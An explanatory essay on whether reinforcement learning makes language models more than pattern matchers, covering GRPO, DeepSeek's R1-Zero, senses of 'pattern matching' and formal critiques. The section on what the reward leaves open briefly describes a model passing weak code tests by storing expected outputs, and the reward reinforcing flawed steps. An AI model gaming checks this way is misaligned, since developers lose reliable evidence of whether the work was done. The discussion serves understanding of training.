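# Is reinforcement learning on language models merely pattern matching?

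## How language models are trained, and what reinforcement learning changes

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict an enormous body of existing text, most of it by human writers. In the second, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, and training makes the answers that score well more likely. Since late 2024, RL has contributed greatly to the models' ability to do mathematics and write code. Both critics and admirers describe the result as "pattern matching", but they disagree about what the phrase implies, and in particular about whether it still fits a model trained with RL.

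### Predicting the next token

Before a model processes any text, software splits it into tokens, which range from single characters to whole words. Given the tokens so far, the model always outputs a probability distribution over the next token, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability may go to "Paris", while after "My favourite colour is", it spreads over a dozen colours.

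A model's next-token probabilities define a distribution over whole continuations. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36.

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights, and its first stage of training ran over 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each position in the text, the training software takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Mathematicians call this direction the gradient. A model that has had only this training is called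 a base model.

The training rule is the same for a nursery rhyme, a football report or the last line of a proof, and no label marks which of these calls for thought.

To generate text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again, a process called sampling. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next, and reinforcement learning needs this variation to work.

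### Chain of thought

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it can do very little before answering if it has to answer immediately. It does better on many problems if it writes out intermediate steps first. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* defines reasoning in language models as producing these steps before the final answer. The steps are usually called a chain of thought. For example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 might list the primes, keep a running total (2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10, and so on) and then state 77. Each partial total goes back into the input, so the next step can use it.

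Researchers first got this behaviour by including a few worked examples in the prompt, or by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. The newer reasoning models do it unprompted and at length, sometimes for thousands of tokens. The chain of thought is still sampled text, and it is not guaranteed to record how the model computed the answer.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward

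Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, called the reward. A reward is verifiable when a program computes it by checking the answer. Lambert gives two examples in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models. For the primes question, the program extracts the final answer and gives a 1 if it is 77 and a 0 otherwise. For a request to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function on a few inputs and gives a 1 if all the outputs are right.

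RL on human preferences, the older method used to train the first ChatGPT, scores answers with a second model trained to predict which ones people would rank higher. Both methods can update the weights in the same way, and many developers now mix the two kinds of reward.

The most widely used recipe comes from Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, and goes by the name of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. One round of it looks like this:

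1. Sample several answers to the same problem from the current model.
2. Run the checker on each.
3. Compare each reward with the average for the group. The difference, usually rescaled, is the answer's advantage.
4. Change the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less so.

Then the software moves on to other problems and does it all again.

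Suppose the model tries the primes question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25, and their standard deviation, which measures how far they spread around the average, is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation.

| Final answer | What happened | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage after dividing |
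|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | Correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 78 | Counted 1 as a prime | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 75 | Left out 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 58 | Stopped at 17 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The one success gets a strong push up, and each failure gets a weaker push down. With three successes and one failure, the failure gets the stronger push, at −1.73, while each success gets +0.58.

If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. This happens often. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that if a model has a chance p of solving a problem, a group of G answers will be all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 5% success rate and eight answers per group, that is about two groups in three.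 Across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a collection with measured success rates, they put the share at 44% for groups of eight. So developers often drop problems that are too easy or too hard for the model. A common filter, according to Lambert in *Lecture 5*, keeps problems that the model solves between roughly 20% and 80% of the time.

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. Some researchers leave it out because it gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, which they regard as a bias. But Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the model may learn the most from a hard problem with one success among many failures, and leaving out the division removes that problem's extra weight.

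The change to the weights fits in one formula, the policy-gradient update ("policy" is the RL term for the model in training):

$$\Delta\theta \;=\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\!\left(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

- θ stands for all the weights together, and Δθ for the change to them.
- α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
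- G is the number of sampled answers (four in the example), and i numbers them from 1 to G.
- A_i is the advantage of answer i.
- T_i is the number of tokens in answer i, and t numbers those tokens from 1 to T_i.
- x is the problem, y_{i,t} is token t of answer i, and y_{i,<t} is everything in that answer before token t.
- π_θ(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t}) is the probability that the model, with its current weights, gives to that token at that point.
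- log is the logarithm, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum.
- ∇_θ is the gradient: the direction in which to move the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest.
- The two Σ signs add up over the tokens of each answer and over the answers in the group.

In *Lecture 3*, Lambert explains the formula as the product of two terms. The gradient term identifies which weights made the chosen token likely, and the advantage measures how good that choice was. Versions used in practice also limit how far one update can move a probability, and sometimes add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

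If we replace the sampled answers with human text and set every advantage to 1, the formula becomes the next-token prediction update from the first stage. Both stages adjust the weights to make particular tokens more likely in particular contexts. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates the text itself, and the update can also make tokens less likely. Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, thinks the first difference matters a lot. Imitation is useful for getting a model to succeed sometimes, but Wei would then have it learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from a person's.

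DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, skipping the usual intermediate step in which a model imitates example answers. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 sampled answers apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, although length was not part of the reward.

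### What the reward leaves open

R1-Zero was rewarded for reaching a correct result and for following a format, which required it to put its reasoning between the right markers. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the reward was given "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". It did not credit good ideas within a failed attempt or penalize mistakes the model later corrected.

In the primes example, a response that wrongly counts 9 as a prime and omits both 2 and 7 also arrives at 77, because the errors cancel, so it earns a 1. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so the update makes the mistaken steps more probable along with the rest. Training on many problems mostly corrects this. Bad arithmetic rarely produces the right number, so steps that tend to occur in correct answers become more probable and other steps become less so. But training selects steps for their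 correlation with success, so it can reinforce any method that has that correlation, even a flawed one.

In Lambert's Fibonacci example, the tests check only the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that computes the sequence correctly passes, but so does one that stores the three expected outputs and returns nonsense for every other input. More tests, and tests the model has not seen, make it harder to pass with stored answers, but the reward still doesn't specify the method the developers want the model to use.

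R1-Zero picked up habits during training that nobody had asked for. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its chains of thought, at places where the model went back over earlier steps. The model also sometimes mixed English and Chinese as it worked, which DeepSeek did not want. For the later model, R1, the company added a reward for sticking to one language, and performance dropped slightly.

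### The dispute

Some argue that reinforcement learning only refines a model's pattern matching. They say the base model has already learned the relevant patterns from human text and sometimes produces good answers, and that reinforcement learning makes it produce them more reliably. Consistent with this view, *DeepSeek-R1* says that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, which lets the base model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen.

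The other side holds that reinforcement learning trains procedures for solving problems. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, says that through RL the model learns to correct its mistakes, break a hard step into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly says that its model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies".

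Lambert lists as an open question whether RL discovers new capabilities or draws out those the model already acquired in pretraining. Both sides can accept the formula above and every number in the R1-Zero run. They disagree about what the weights encode after RL, and people use "pattern matching" for several quite different answers to that question.

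## What "pattern matching" means, and when it explains anything

People use "pattern matching" to describe what a text editor's search box does, what a student does after memorizing last year's exam, and anything a neural network does. The phrase has at least five senses, ranging from the strictest, which implies a lot about what a language model can't do, to the loosest, which implies almost nothing.

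### Five senses

In the oldest computing sense of the term (sense 1, template matching), a program compares an input with a fixed template that somebody wrote beforehand. Text search works this way, as did ELIZA, the chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed and tried the templates that went with them. One template was roughly "anything, then *you*, then anything, then *me*". "It seems that you hate me" fits it, with "hate" in the second gap, so ELIZA inserted "hate" into a prepared reply and printed "What makes you think I hate you?" When no template fitted, it printed a stock line such as "Please go on."

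A template-matching program can't give a useful reply to a sentence its author didn't foresee, and it treats "It seems that you glorp me" exactly like the original. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, mention ELIZA as a case where someone might conclude after a few exchanges that a machine has a mind, then have good reason to withdraw that conclusion. Nobody wrote templates for ChatGPT or Claude, so sense 1 is false of them. Critics who compare them to ELIZA must mean one of the other senses.

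Recall (sense 2) means storing inputs with their outputs, and returning the stored output when the same input comes up again. A system that does only this is a lookup table. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) starts from an extreme case that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. A huge team of researchers writes a good answer in advance to anything a judge might ask, and a machine looks the answers up. Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead, and most of them wouldn't consider it intelligent, even though its conversation is indistinguishable from an adult's.

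Neural networks can memorize. Millière and Buckner point to experiments in which networks correctly reproduced random labels for millions of data points, where there was no rule to find, and to lawsuits documenting that models reproduced long passages of copyrighted text word for word. They treat Blockhead as the null hypothesis, the default explanation unless the evidence counts against it, and they conclude that for language models it does.

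A system that only recalls answers can't answer a question that isn't on its list. This limit doesn't affect Blockhead because its list covers every question, which no real list can. For example, there are about 4 × 10^19 different ways to multiply two ten-digit numbers (counting a × b and b × a as one). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so each weight would have to hold the answers to about 60 million of these problems. A model that only recalls answers will get almost every randomly chosen problem wrong.

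A system relies on surface cues (sense 3) when it picks up on a feature that usually goes with the right answer and gives that answer whenever the feature appears. Such a rule is called a heuristic. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash, his son goes into surgery, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models reliably gave this answer, even when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash or stated that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues think the models had tied the question too quickly to a learned answer. Similarly, early or small models often answered "two" to "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", as many people do, although the ark was Noah's.

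*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), a reply to critics of language-model research in linguistics, gives a grammatical example. McCoy and colleagues had trained recurrent networks, an older design, to turn statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front works on simple sentences, so that "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?" But the same rule turns "The dog that is barking can swim" into "Is the dog that barking can swim?" The networks ended up with a rule of this sort, based on word order rather than sentence structure.

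If a system is pattern matching in the surface-cue sense, it should make errors in a predictable direction, following the cue whenever the cue and the right answer conflict. This prediction can be proven wrong only if someone names the cue before looking at the results, because a critic who sees a mistake first can always find a cue that fits it.

A system can also handle new inputs by swapping fragments that behaved alike in training (sense 4, substitution). Suppose a model's training data shows that (3 + 4) × 2 and (5 + 2) × 2 both equal 14, and that the two brackets gave the same result in every other setting they shared. The data also includes (3 + 4) × 9 = 63. The model can then answer (5 + 2) × 9, which was not in the data, by swapping one bracket for the other, without any grasp of addition. If 6 + 1 never appeared in a setting it shared with those brackets, substitution can't produce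 an answer to (6 + 1) × 9. The inputs that such swaps can reach make up the model's coverage, which researchers have since defined exactly. A model that relies only on substitution can't succeed reliably beyond its coverage.

Success on new combinations of familiar parts is therefore weaker evidence against substitution than it looks. Millière and Buckner describe SCAN, a 2018 test in which a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions and is then tested on combinations left out of its training. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations. Many later ones scored well or perfectly, some because of changes to their design and others because of extra training examples. Extra examples also widen the training's coverage, so success that depends on them doesn't refute substitution.

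In the broadest sense (sense 5, learned statistics), pattern matching means computing any function learned from statistical regularities in data. A network that has learned addition from examples fits this definition whether it adds perfectly or badly. ELIZA does not, because Weizenbaum wrote its rules by hand. The definition also excludes knowing things the data contain no information about, such as next week's lottery numbers. But it rules out hardly any achievement that people argue about, and the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan counts human minds as pattern matchers too.

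The differences show up when a familiar question changes slightly. Suppose a model correctly gives 77 as the sum of all primes below 20. If the same question is asked again with "leaving out 7" added, the right answer is 70.

| Sense of "pattern matching" | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Template matching | Give a useful answer only if someone wrote a template that allows for "leaving out" |
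| 2. Recall | Fail, unless this exact question was in the training text |
| 3. Surface cues | Answer 77, because nearly all the wording goes with 77 |
| 4. Substitution | Answer 70 if swaps lead there from examples it has seen, and otherwise fail |
| 5. Learned statistics | Answer 70, 77 or anything else |

### What an explanation has to do

In a mock examination for a medical degree in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), the examiners ask why opium makes people sleep. The candidate replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The examiners applaud and admit him to the profession.

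Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects philosophers' complaints about this answer. If the virtue is just opium's regular effect of sending people to sleep, the explanation is circular. In 1665, Joseph Glanvill called the similar idea that fire burns because of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". If the virtue is something more, it is a mystery. Either way, the candidate has left out how opium works. Opium contains morphine and related compounds, which bind to opiate receptors in the brain and resemble peptides that the body makes and that bind to the same receptors.

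"It solves equations by pattern matching" can be circular in the same way as the candidate's reply. If "pattern matching" covers whatever the model has learned to do with its inputs, the sentence means only that the model solves equations by doing what it has learned to do with equations. Malebranche, another critic whom Taylor quotes, complained that philosophers gave fire a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening and softening. It is just as easy to credit a language model with separate pattern-matching abilities for algebra, ciphers and chess.

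The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *What makes a good theory?* that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and the more it forbids, the better. A successful prediction supports the theory only if it was risky, meaning that someone who didn't know the theory would have expected a different result. This is the most demanding standard, but an explanation of a model's behaviour can also be useful in two other ways. It can explain a contrast, such as why the model manages one task and not another, or it can name a mechanism, as the receptor explanation of opium's effects does.

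Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes one camp of philosophers who hold that every scientific explanation is contrastive and another who hold that none is. Contrasts can be useful without settling this dispute. Taylor notes that even the dormitive virtue explains more when used in a contrast. "Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue" at least identifies the opium, rather than the bedding, as the cause. The surface-cue sense supports a contrast of this kind: the model got the original surgeon riddle right and the altered one wrong because it relied on the wording they share. The learned-statistics sense can't explain that difference, since the model applied the same learned function both times.

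In *Fake Explanations*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a teacher who shows physics students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm, because the teacher turned the plate around before the students came in. Some students suggest air currents or strange metals, and Yudkowsky imagines one who vaguely mentions heat conduction. But heat conduction should make the near side warmer. A student who cites it for the opposite result could cite it for any result, and in Yudkowsky's view an explanation that fits every outcome equally well carries no knowledge.

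A commenter on the post rightly objected that heat conduction has equations behind it, unlike phlogiston (a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off). Pattern matching, in senses 1 to 4, also has definite consequences that anybody can work out. A speaker who doesn't work them out is using the phrase the way the student used "heat conduction".

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about the noun "emergence" and suggests testing a sentence by deleting the word, or replacing it with "magic", to see whether the sentence conveys anything different. Yudkowsky accepts "emerges from" when a specific model with moving parts follows it. Whether "pattern matching" passes the test also depends on the rest of the sentence. "The model solved the equation by pattern matching" conveys just as much without its last three words. But if we delete the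 reason from "the model answered 'the mother' because it matched the opening of the riddle and ignored the change", we lose a prediction about the next riddle.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* defends broad labels, pointing out that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys more than "consciousness is a phenomenon". Similarly, a newcomer can learn from the phrase "learned statistics" that nobody programmed the model's grammar or arithmetic, and that the training data are a sensible place to look for the source of an error. The phrase is a good answer for someone who wants to know how language models differ from ordinary software, but not for someone who wants to know why a model can do one thing and not another, or what it will be able to do next year.

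People often change what they mean by "pattern matching" while using the phrase. Brodsky's article for IBM, *AI's mathematical mirage*, describes a 2024 study in which Apple researchers altered school mathematics problems and most language models did significantly worse. Ash Minhas, a technical content manager at IBM, concludes that the models can't reason and are "just pattern matching". The second claim is reasonable in the surface-cue sense, because a model that relies on surface cues should score lower when the surface changes, and most did. But GPT-4 did notably better than the others. Minhas wonders whether its training included data of this type, in which case "maybe it's still just doing pattern matching".

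It might be, and someone could test the suggestion by inventing kinds of alteration that the training data can't have contained. Until then, Minhas is applying the same label to the models that failed and the model that did well, so the label doesn't explain the difference between them.

### The deflationary argument

Many people who call language models pattern matchers have an argument in mind, although they seldom write it out. Philosophers call arguments of this type deflationary, because they are meant to take the air out of claims that a machine thinks or reasons. Applied to reinforcement learning, it goes like this:

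1. Training fits a language model to statistical regularities in text.
2. So a language model is a pattern matcher.
3. Pattern matchers can't reason.
4. So reinforcement learning on a language model can't produce reasoning.

Step 1 fairly describes how developers make a base model. Step 2 follows from it if, and only if, "pattern matcher" means a model that has learned statistics. Knowing that a model learned from regularities doesn't tell us whether it learned a list of answers, a set of surface cues or an exact procedure.

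Step 3 is appealing because of other senses of "pattern matching". ELIZA and Blockhead are convincing examples of systems that produce good sentences without reasoning, and a model that says "the mother" when the mother is dead isn't reasoning at that moment either. But nobody has shown that step 3 holds when the phrase means learned statistics, which include a network that has learned to carry out an algorithm step by step. The argument looks valid only because steps 2 and 3 use the same phrase with different meanings.

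If "pattern matching" keeps the same meaning throughout the argument, either step 2 or step 3 lacks support. If it means using learned statistics, step 3 becomes the claim that nothing learned from data could amount to reasoning, which is the point in dispute. If it means recall or reliance on surface cues, step 3 is much safer, but step 2 no longer follows from step 1 and has to be tested for a particular model on particular inputs. Substitution falls between these two. In that sense, step 2 could well be true of many models on many tasks, and whether step 3 is true depends on how strictly we define reasoning.

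Step 4 also has a gap, because reinforcement learning changes the weights. Even if a base model did nothing but recall, it might do more than that after training like R1-Zero's. The argument needs a further premise, that this kind of training can't give a model a new way of processing its input. There are serious arguments for something close to that, based on how reinforcement learning picks among answers that the base model already produces. Calling the model a "pattern matcher" doesn't support them.

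Linguists have a nearly identical dispute. In 1957 Noam Chomsky offered the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although nobody would have said it. Simple Markov models, which predict the next word from the last few, couldn't distinguish ungrammatical sentences from rare ones. Some linguists now argue that language models don't capture language either. They reason that language is a system of rules over structures, while language models, like Markov models, are statistical models of strings of words, and string statistics are known to be insufficient. Futrell and Mahowald call this argument the String Statistics Strawman.

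They accept most of the premises but reject the last step. A system that learns from strings may still represent more than strings. Children learn language from sound, and we don't conclude that they can represent only sound. A system that assigns probabilities can also represent structure. For example, a probabilistic context-free grammar assigns a probability to a sentence using rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases.

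Their best evidence is a follow-up to the experiment on questions. Ahuja and colleagues used the same dataset with a different and more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure. Since both sets of networks learned from the same strings, "it learned from strings" can't explain why one got the wrong rule and the other got the right one. This was a small experiment about grammar, and it doesn't show that reinforcement learning has a comparable effect on mathematics. But it does show that changing the objective can change what a model learns from the same data, and reinforcement learning changes the objective.

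### Two descriptions of the same thing

Some versions of the argument describe the model at an even lower level, saying that it only multiplies matrices or only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call the inference from such a description to "so it can't reason" the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a set of hammers hitting strings, yet it can produce harmony, and a brain is a mass of firing neurons, yet it can reason. To justify the inference, a critic would have to show that nothing fitting the description could reason, and nobody has shown that for matrix multiplication.

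Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for a debunking explanation to replace one in terms of reasoning. The two explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the debunking explanation must be better.

"It only predicts the next token" tends to fail the first condition. Next-token prediction covers a vast range of tasks, and some of them call for reasoning. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting the end of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A model may fail to learn reasoning from such tasks, but the training objective gives us no reason to assume that.

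On the second condition, low-level explanations are simple but uninformative. Matrix multiplication produces everything a model outputs. Grzankowski (2024) had already made this complaint in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, arguing that a model predicts tokens whether it is replying about baseball or baking, and that this fact leaves simple questions about either reply unanswered.

Grzankowski and colleagues contrast this with what they call superficial pattern matching, which does make predictions. Their example is the Sally-Anne task, in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the model must say where the second will look for it. A model that relies on superficial features should have trouble when small details of the story change. A model that can keep track of what people believe should handle those changes, as well as other tests of the same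 ability. Both models would multiply matrices, so that description doesn't predict which result we would see.

Facts about training sometimes do compete with other explanations of a model's output. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that if a model reports having conscious experiences, the many such reports in its training text may explain the output completely. Similarly, if the full solution to a mathematics problem was in the training text, recall accounts for the answer and we don't need reasoning to explain it.

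To decide whether a high-level description is accurate or merely allowed, Futrell and Mahowald borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns". The usual illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. The rules apply only to individual cells, but one arrangement of five cells, the glider, moves diagonally across the grid, one square every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 squares further along, if nothing gets in its way, without computing a single cell. Although a glider consists only of cells, someone who refused to talk about gliders would lose this shortcut.

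Beliefs are a messier case but probably a closer comparison. Dennett pointed out that people believe things they have never thought about, such as that the moon is not made of cheese. There may be nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to such a belief. We can still predict what people will do by attributing beliefs to them, and on this view that is enough to make the pattern real.

By this standard, a model adds if describing it as adding predicts its answers to new sums better than the alternatives do. Reliance on surface cues is also a high-level description, and it is the better one where it predicts the model's mistakes, as it does with the surgeon riddle. A model can add by multiplying matrices, so those two descriptions don't compete. Adding does compete with copying the answer to the most similar sum, since the two give different answers to most new sums. So the objection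 from levels answers the argument from learned statistics, but whether a model is pattern matching in the narrower senses still depends on evidence. Millière and Buckner point out that a model's architecture, size, training data and objective are often not enough to settle this, so someone has to study the trained model's behaviour and inner workings.

### Højer's Markov argument

The best reply is *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025), which ties the loose phrase "statistical pattern matcher" to definite mathematics. A process is Markov if its next state depends only on its current state. A language model can read at most some number L of tokens at a time, and its next-token probabilities depend only on those tokens. If we treat the last L tokens as the state, the model is a Markov process of order L. The function that maps each context to next-token probabilities is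 a Markov kernel.

A reasoner, Højer suggests, would have a kernel with certain invariances. If we change a problem in a way that makes no logical difference, the probabilities should stay the same, and if a conclusion follows by a valid rule, the model should give it a probability close to 1. In symbols:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\;\kappa_\theta(\cdot\mid t(x))\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon_T \quad\text{for every change } t \text{ in } T$$

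$$\kappa_\theta(y\mid x)\;\ge\;1-\delta_r \quad\text{whenever } y \text{ follows from } x \text{ by rule } r$$

- κ_θ is the kernel of a model with weights θ, and x is a context.
- T is a set of changes that preserve the logic, such as giving a character another name, and t(x) is the context after one of them.
- TV is the total variation distance: half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.
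- ε_T is a limit on how far such a change can shift the model's probabilities.
- r is a rule of inference, such as *modus ponens*: from "if P then Q" and "P", conclude Q.
- δ_r is a limit on how much probability the model withholds from the right conclusion.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a word problem about Sophie a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, but gives them 0.7 and 0.3 when the name is changed to Ahmed. The distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2, so ε_T is at least 0.2. Small error rates also compound over repeated steps. If a model applies a rule correctly 97% of the time, a proof that uses the rule 20 times is correct only about 54% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and the model never corrects one.

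Højer argues that nothing in training forces ε_T or δ_r to be small. Training rewards matching the text, and at most loosely enforces the text's strong regularities. On this view, what looks like reasoning is the model reproducing those regularities, with no guarantee that they will hold in the next case. Højer cites several studies in which models contradicted themselves or changed their answers for irrelevant reasons.

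Chain of thought doesn't change Højer's mind either. It lets a model compute things it couldn't if it had to answer at once. But the model still applies the same kernel over and over, and in one study that Højer cites, even chains of thought that made no sense improved performance on certain tasks. Højer would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", the term statisticians use for generalizing from a sample.

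The Markov premise is true, but it rules out very little. The term "Markov model" brings to mind the programs Chomsky argued against, which used only a few words of context. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 100,000 of them has 10^500,000 possible full contexts. No training run could fill in a table of that size, so the weights have to compute the probabilities, and the Markov property doesn't restrict how they do it.

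A program can add two numbers the way children learn to at school, working from the right and writing down each digit and carry. What it writes next depends only on what is already on the page, so it is a finite-order Markov process. It correctly computes every sum that fits on the page, so ε_T and δ_r are both zero. Højer's conclusion therefore can't come from the Markov premise and must come from the claims about training.

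Højer is right that training doesn't guarantee a model will be consistent, which is a serious concern for anyone who relies on its proofs without checking them. But the training objective doesn't prevent consistency either, so a model could still learn it.

Højer also describes the objective as matching a body of text, which fits a base model much better than one trained with reinforcement learning. With a verifiable reward, the score depends on whether the answer is right. Two wordings of the same problem have the same right answer, so if both come up in training, the updates push the model toward giving the same answer to both. This encourages a small ε_T more directly than next-token prediction does, but doesn't guarantee one. The reward can also strengthen bad steps, as in the primes example, and it acts only on the problems that developers choose to include.

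Contradictions like those Højer cites sometimes have causes other than a lack of reasoning. When an irrelevant change alters a model's answer, Højer takes this to show that the apparent reasoning came from regularities in the data. But models have also been notoriously bad at counting the letter r in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues trace this to the way text is split into tokens. The model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so they think the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

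A model might also run a correct procedure most of the time and occasionally follow a misleading surface cue. A single value of ε_T can't distinguish this model from one that relies only on cues, but the distribution of errors is more informative. Errors from relying on cues should cluster where the cue misleads, even in one-step problems, while errors from slips in a procedure should become more common as the number of steps grows.

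The weakest part of the case is Højer's passing remark that good scores on these measures would only illustrate how stable the kernel is. If so, no result could count as evidence of reasoning, and "statistical pattern matcher" again means only learned statistics. The measures are more useful than this remark implies. Højer plans to use them on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with artificial training data whose logical structure is known in advance. They would suit reinforcement learning just as well. A researcher could measure ε_T on the same altered problems before and after the training. If reinforcement learning only strengthens the model's reliance on surface cues, ε_T should stay large on the changes that break those cues, however much the model's ordinary score rises. If it builds procedures, ε_T should fall, including on kinds of change that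 the training never contained.

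## A precise definition of pattern matching and its limits

Of the five senses of pattern matching, only substitution has an exact mathematical definition. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define which swaps a set of training examples supports. They use this definition to work out, before testing any model, which new inputs a model could get right by swapping alone.

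### Swaps and coverage

Take a task whose inputs are sequences of tokens, all the same length, each with one right output. A fragment is the tokens at some chosen positions, such as the first two, and its context is the rest of the input. Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if the training data contain both of them in at least k shared contexts, and swapping one for the other never changes the output in any of those contexts. In symbols:

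$$u \equiv_k v \;\iff\; |C(u,v)| \ge k \;\text{ and }\; f(u,c)=f(v,c)\ \text{ for every } c \in C(u,v)$$

- u and v are fragments at the same positions, and c is a context.
- C(u,v) is the set of contexts that the training data contain with both u and v, and |C(u,v)| is how many there are.
- f(u,c) is the right output for fragment u in context c.
- k is the amount of evidence required. A single disagreement rules out equivalence, however many contexts agree.

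Coverage is the set of inputs that can be reached from a training example by a chain of such swaps. Chang and colleagues use "pattern matching" to mean generalization that relies on these swaps. This kind of generalization is possible only inside coverage.

A toy task with three tokens, A, B and C, shows how this works. Each input has three tokens, so there are 27 inputs. One rule combines the first two tokens into a hidden token, and another rule combines the hidden token with the third token to give the output. The learner sees only inputs and outputs, and the training data contain six examples: ABA → C, ABB → A, ABC → B, CAA → C, CAB → A and BCA → B. They fit in a grid:

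| First two tokens | Third token A | Third token B | Third token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | C | A | B |
| CA | C | A | ? |
| BC | B | ? | ? |

AB and CA share two contexts and give the same output in both, so they are functionally 2-equivalent. Replacing CA with AB turns the unseen input CAC into ABC, which has the output B. So CAC is covered, and the predicted answer is B.

BCC is not covered. BC shares one context with the other pairs and gives a different output there, so no swap is available. Choosing other fragments, such as the first token alone, adds no swaps either. Suppose the first rule turns AB and CA into A, and BC into B. No training example shows what the second rule does with B followed by C, so the answer could be A, B or C and all six examples would still be right. The training examples also don't determine the outputs for BCB or for the 18 inputs that start with an unseen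 pair.

Even a covered prediction can be wrong, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. AB and CA might lead to different hidden tokens that happen to produce the same outputs when the third token is A or B. If the second rule is random, two different hidden tokens match in both contexts one time in nine. A larger k makes such coincidences rarer.

### Experiments on random rules

Chang and colleagues trained models from scratch on a larger version of this task, with 50 tokens and a random table for each rule. The models had the same design as GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019. They withheld 30% of the entries in each table, so that no training example used them, and drew 10,000 examples from the remaining combinations.

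On inputs that needed a withheld entry, accuracy stayed at about 2%, or one in 50, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Because the table is random, a withheld entry can't be worked out from the others, and nobody could do better than this 2% chance rate. The result confirms that the task can be solved only by substitution, and it isn't evidence of a weakness in the models.

The results inside coverage, where every step had appeared in training but the particular combination had not, are more informative. Accuracy rose with k, the number of shared contexts supporting the necessary swaps. On inputs with little support, it improved late or not at all. With 5,000 training examples, every test input of this kind was covered at k = 1, yet the models needed about 20,000 examples to get nearly all of them right.

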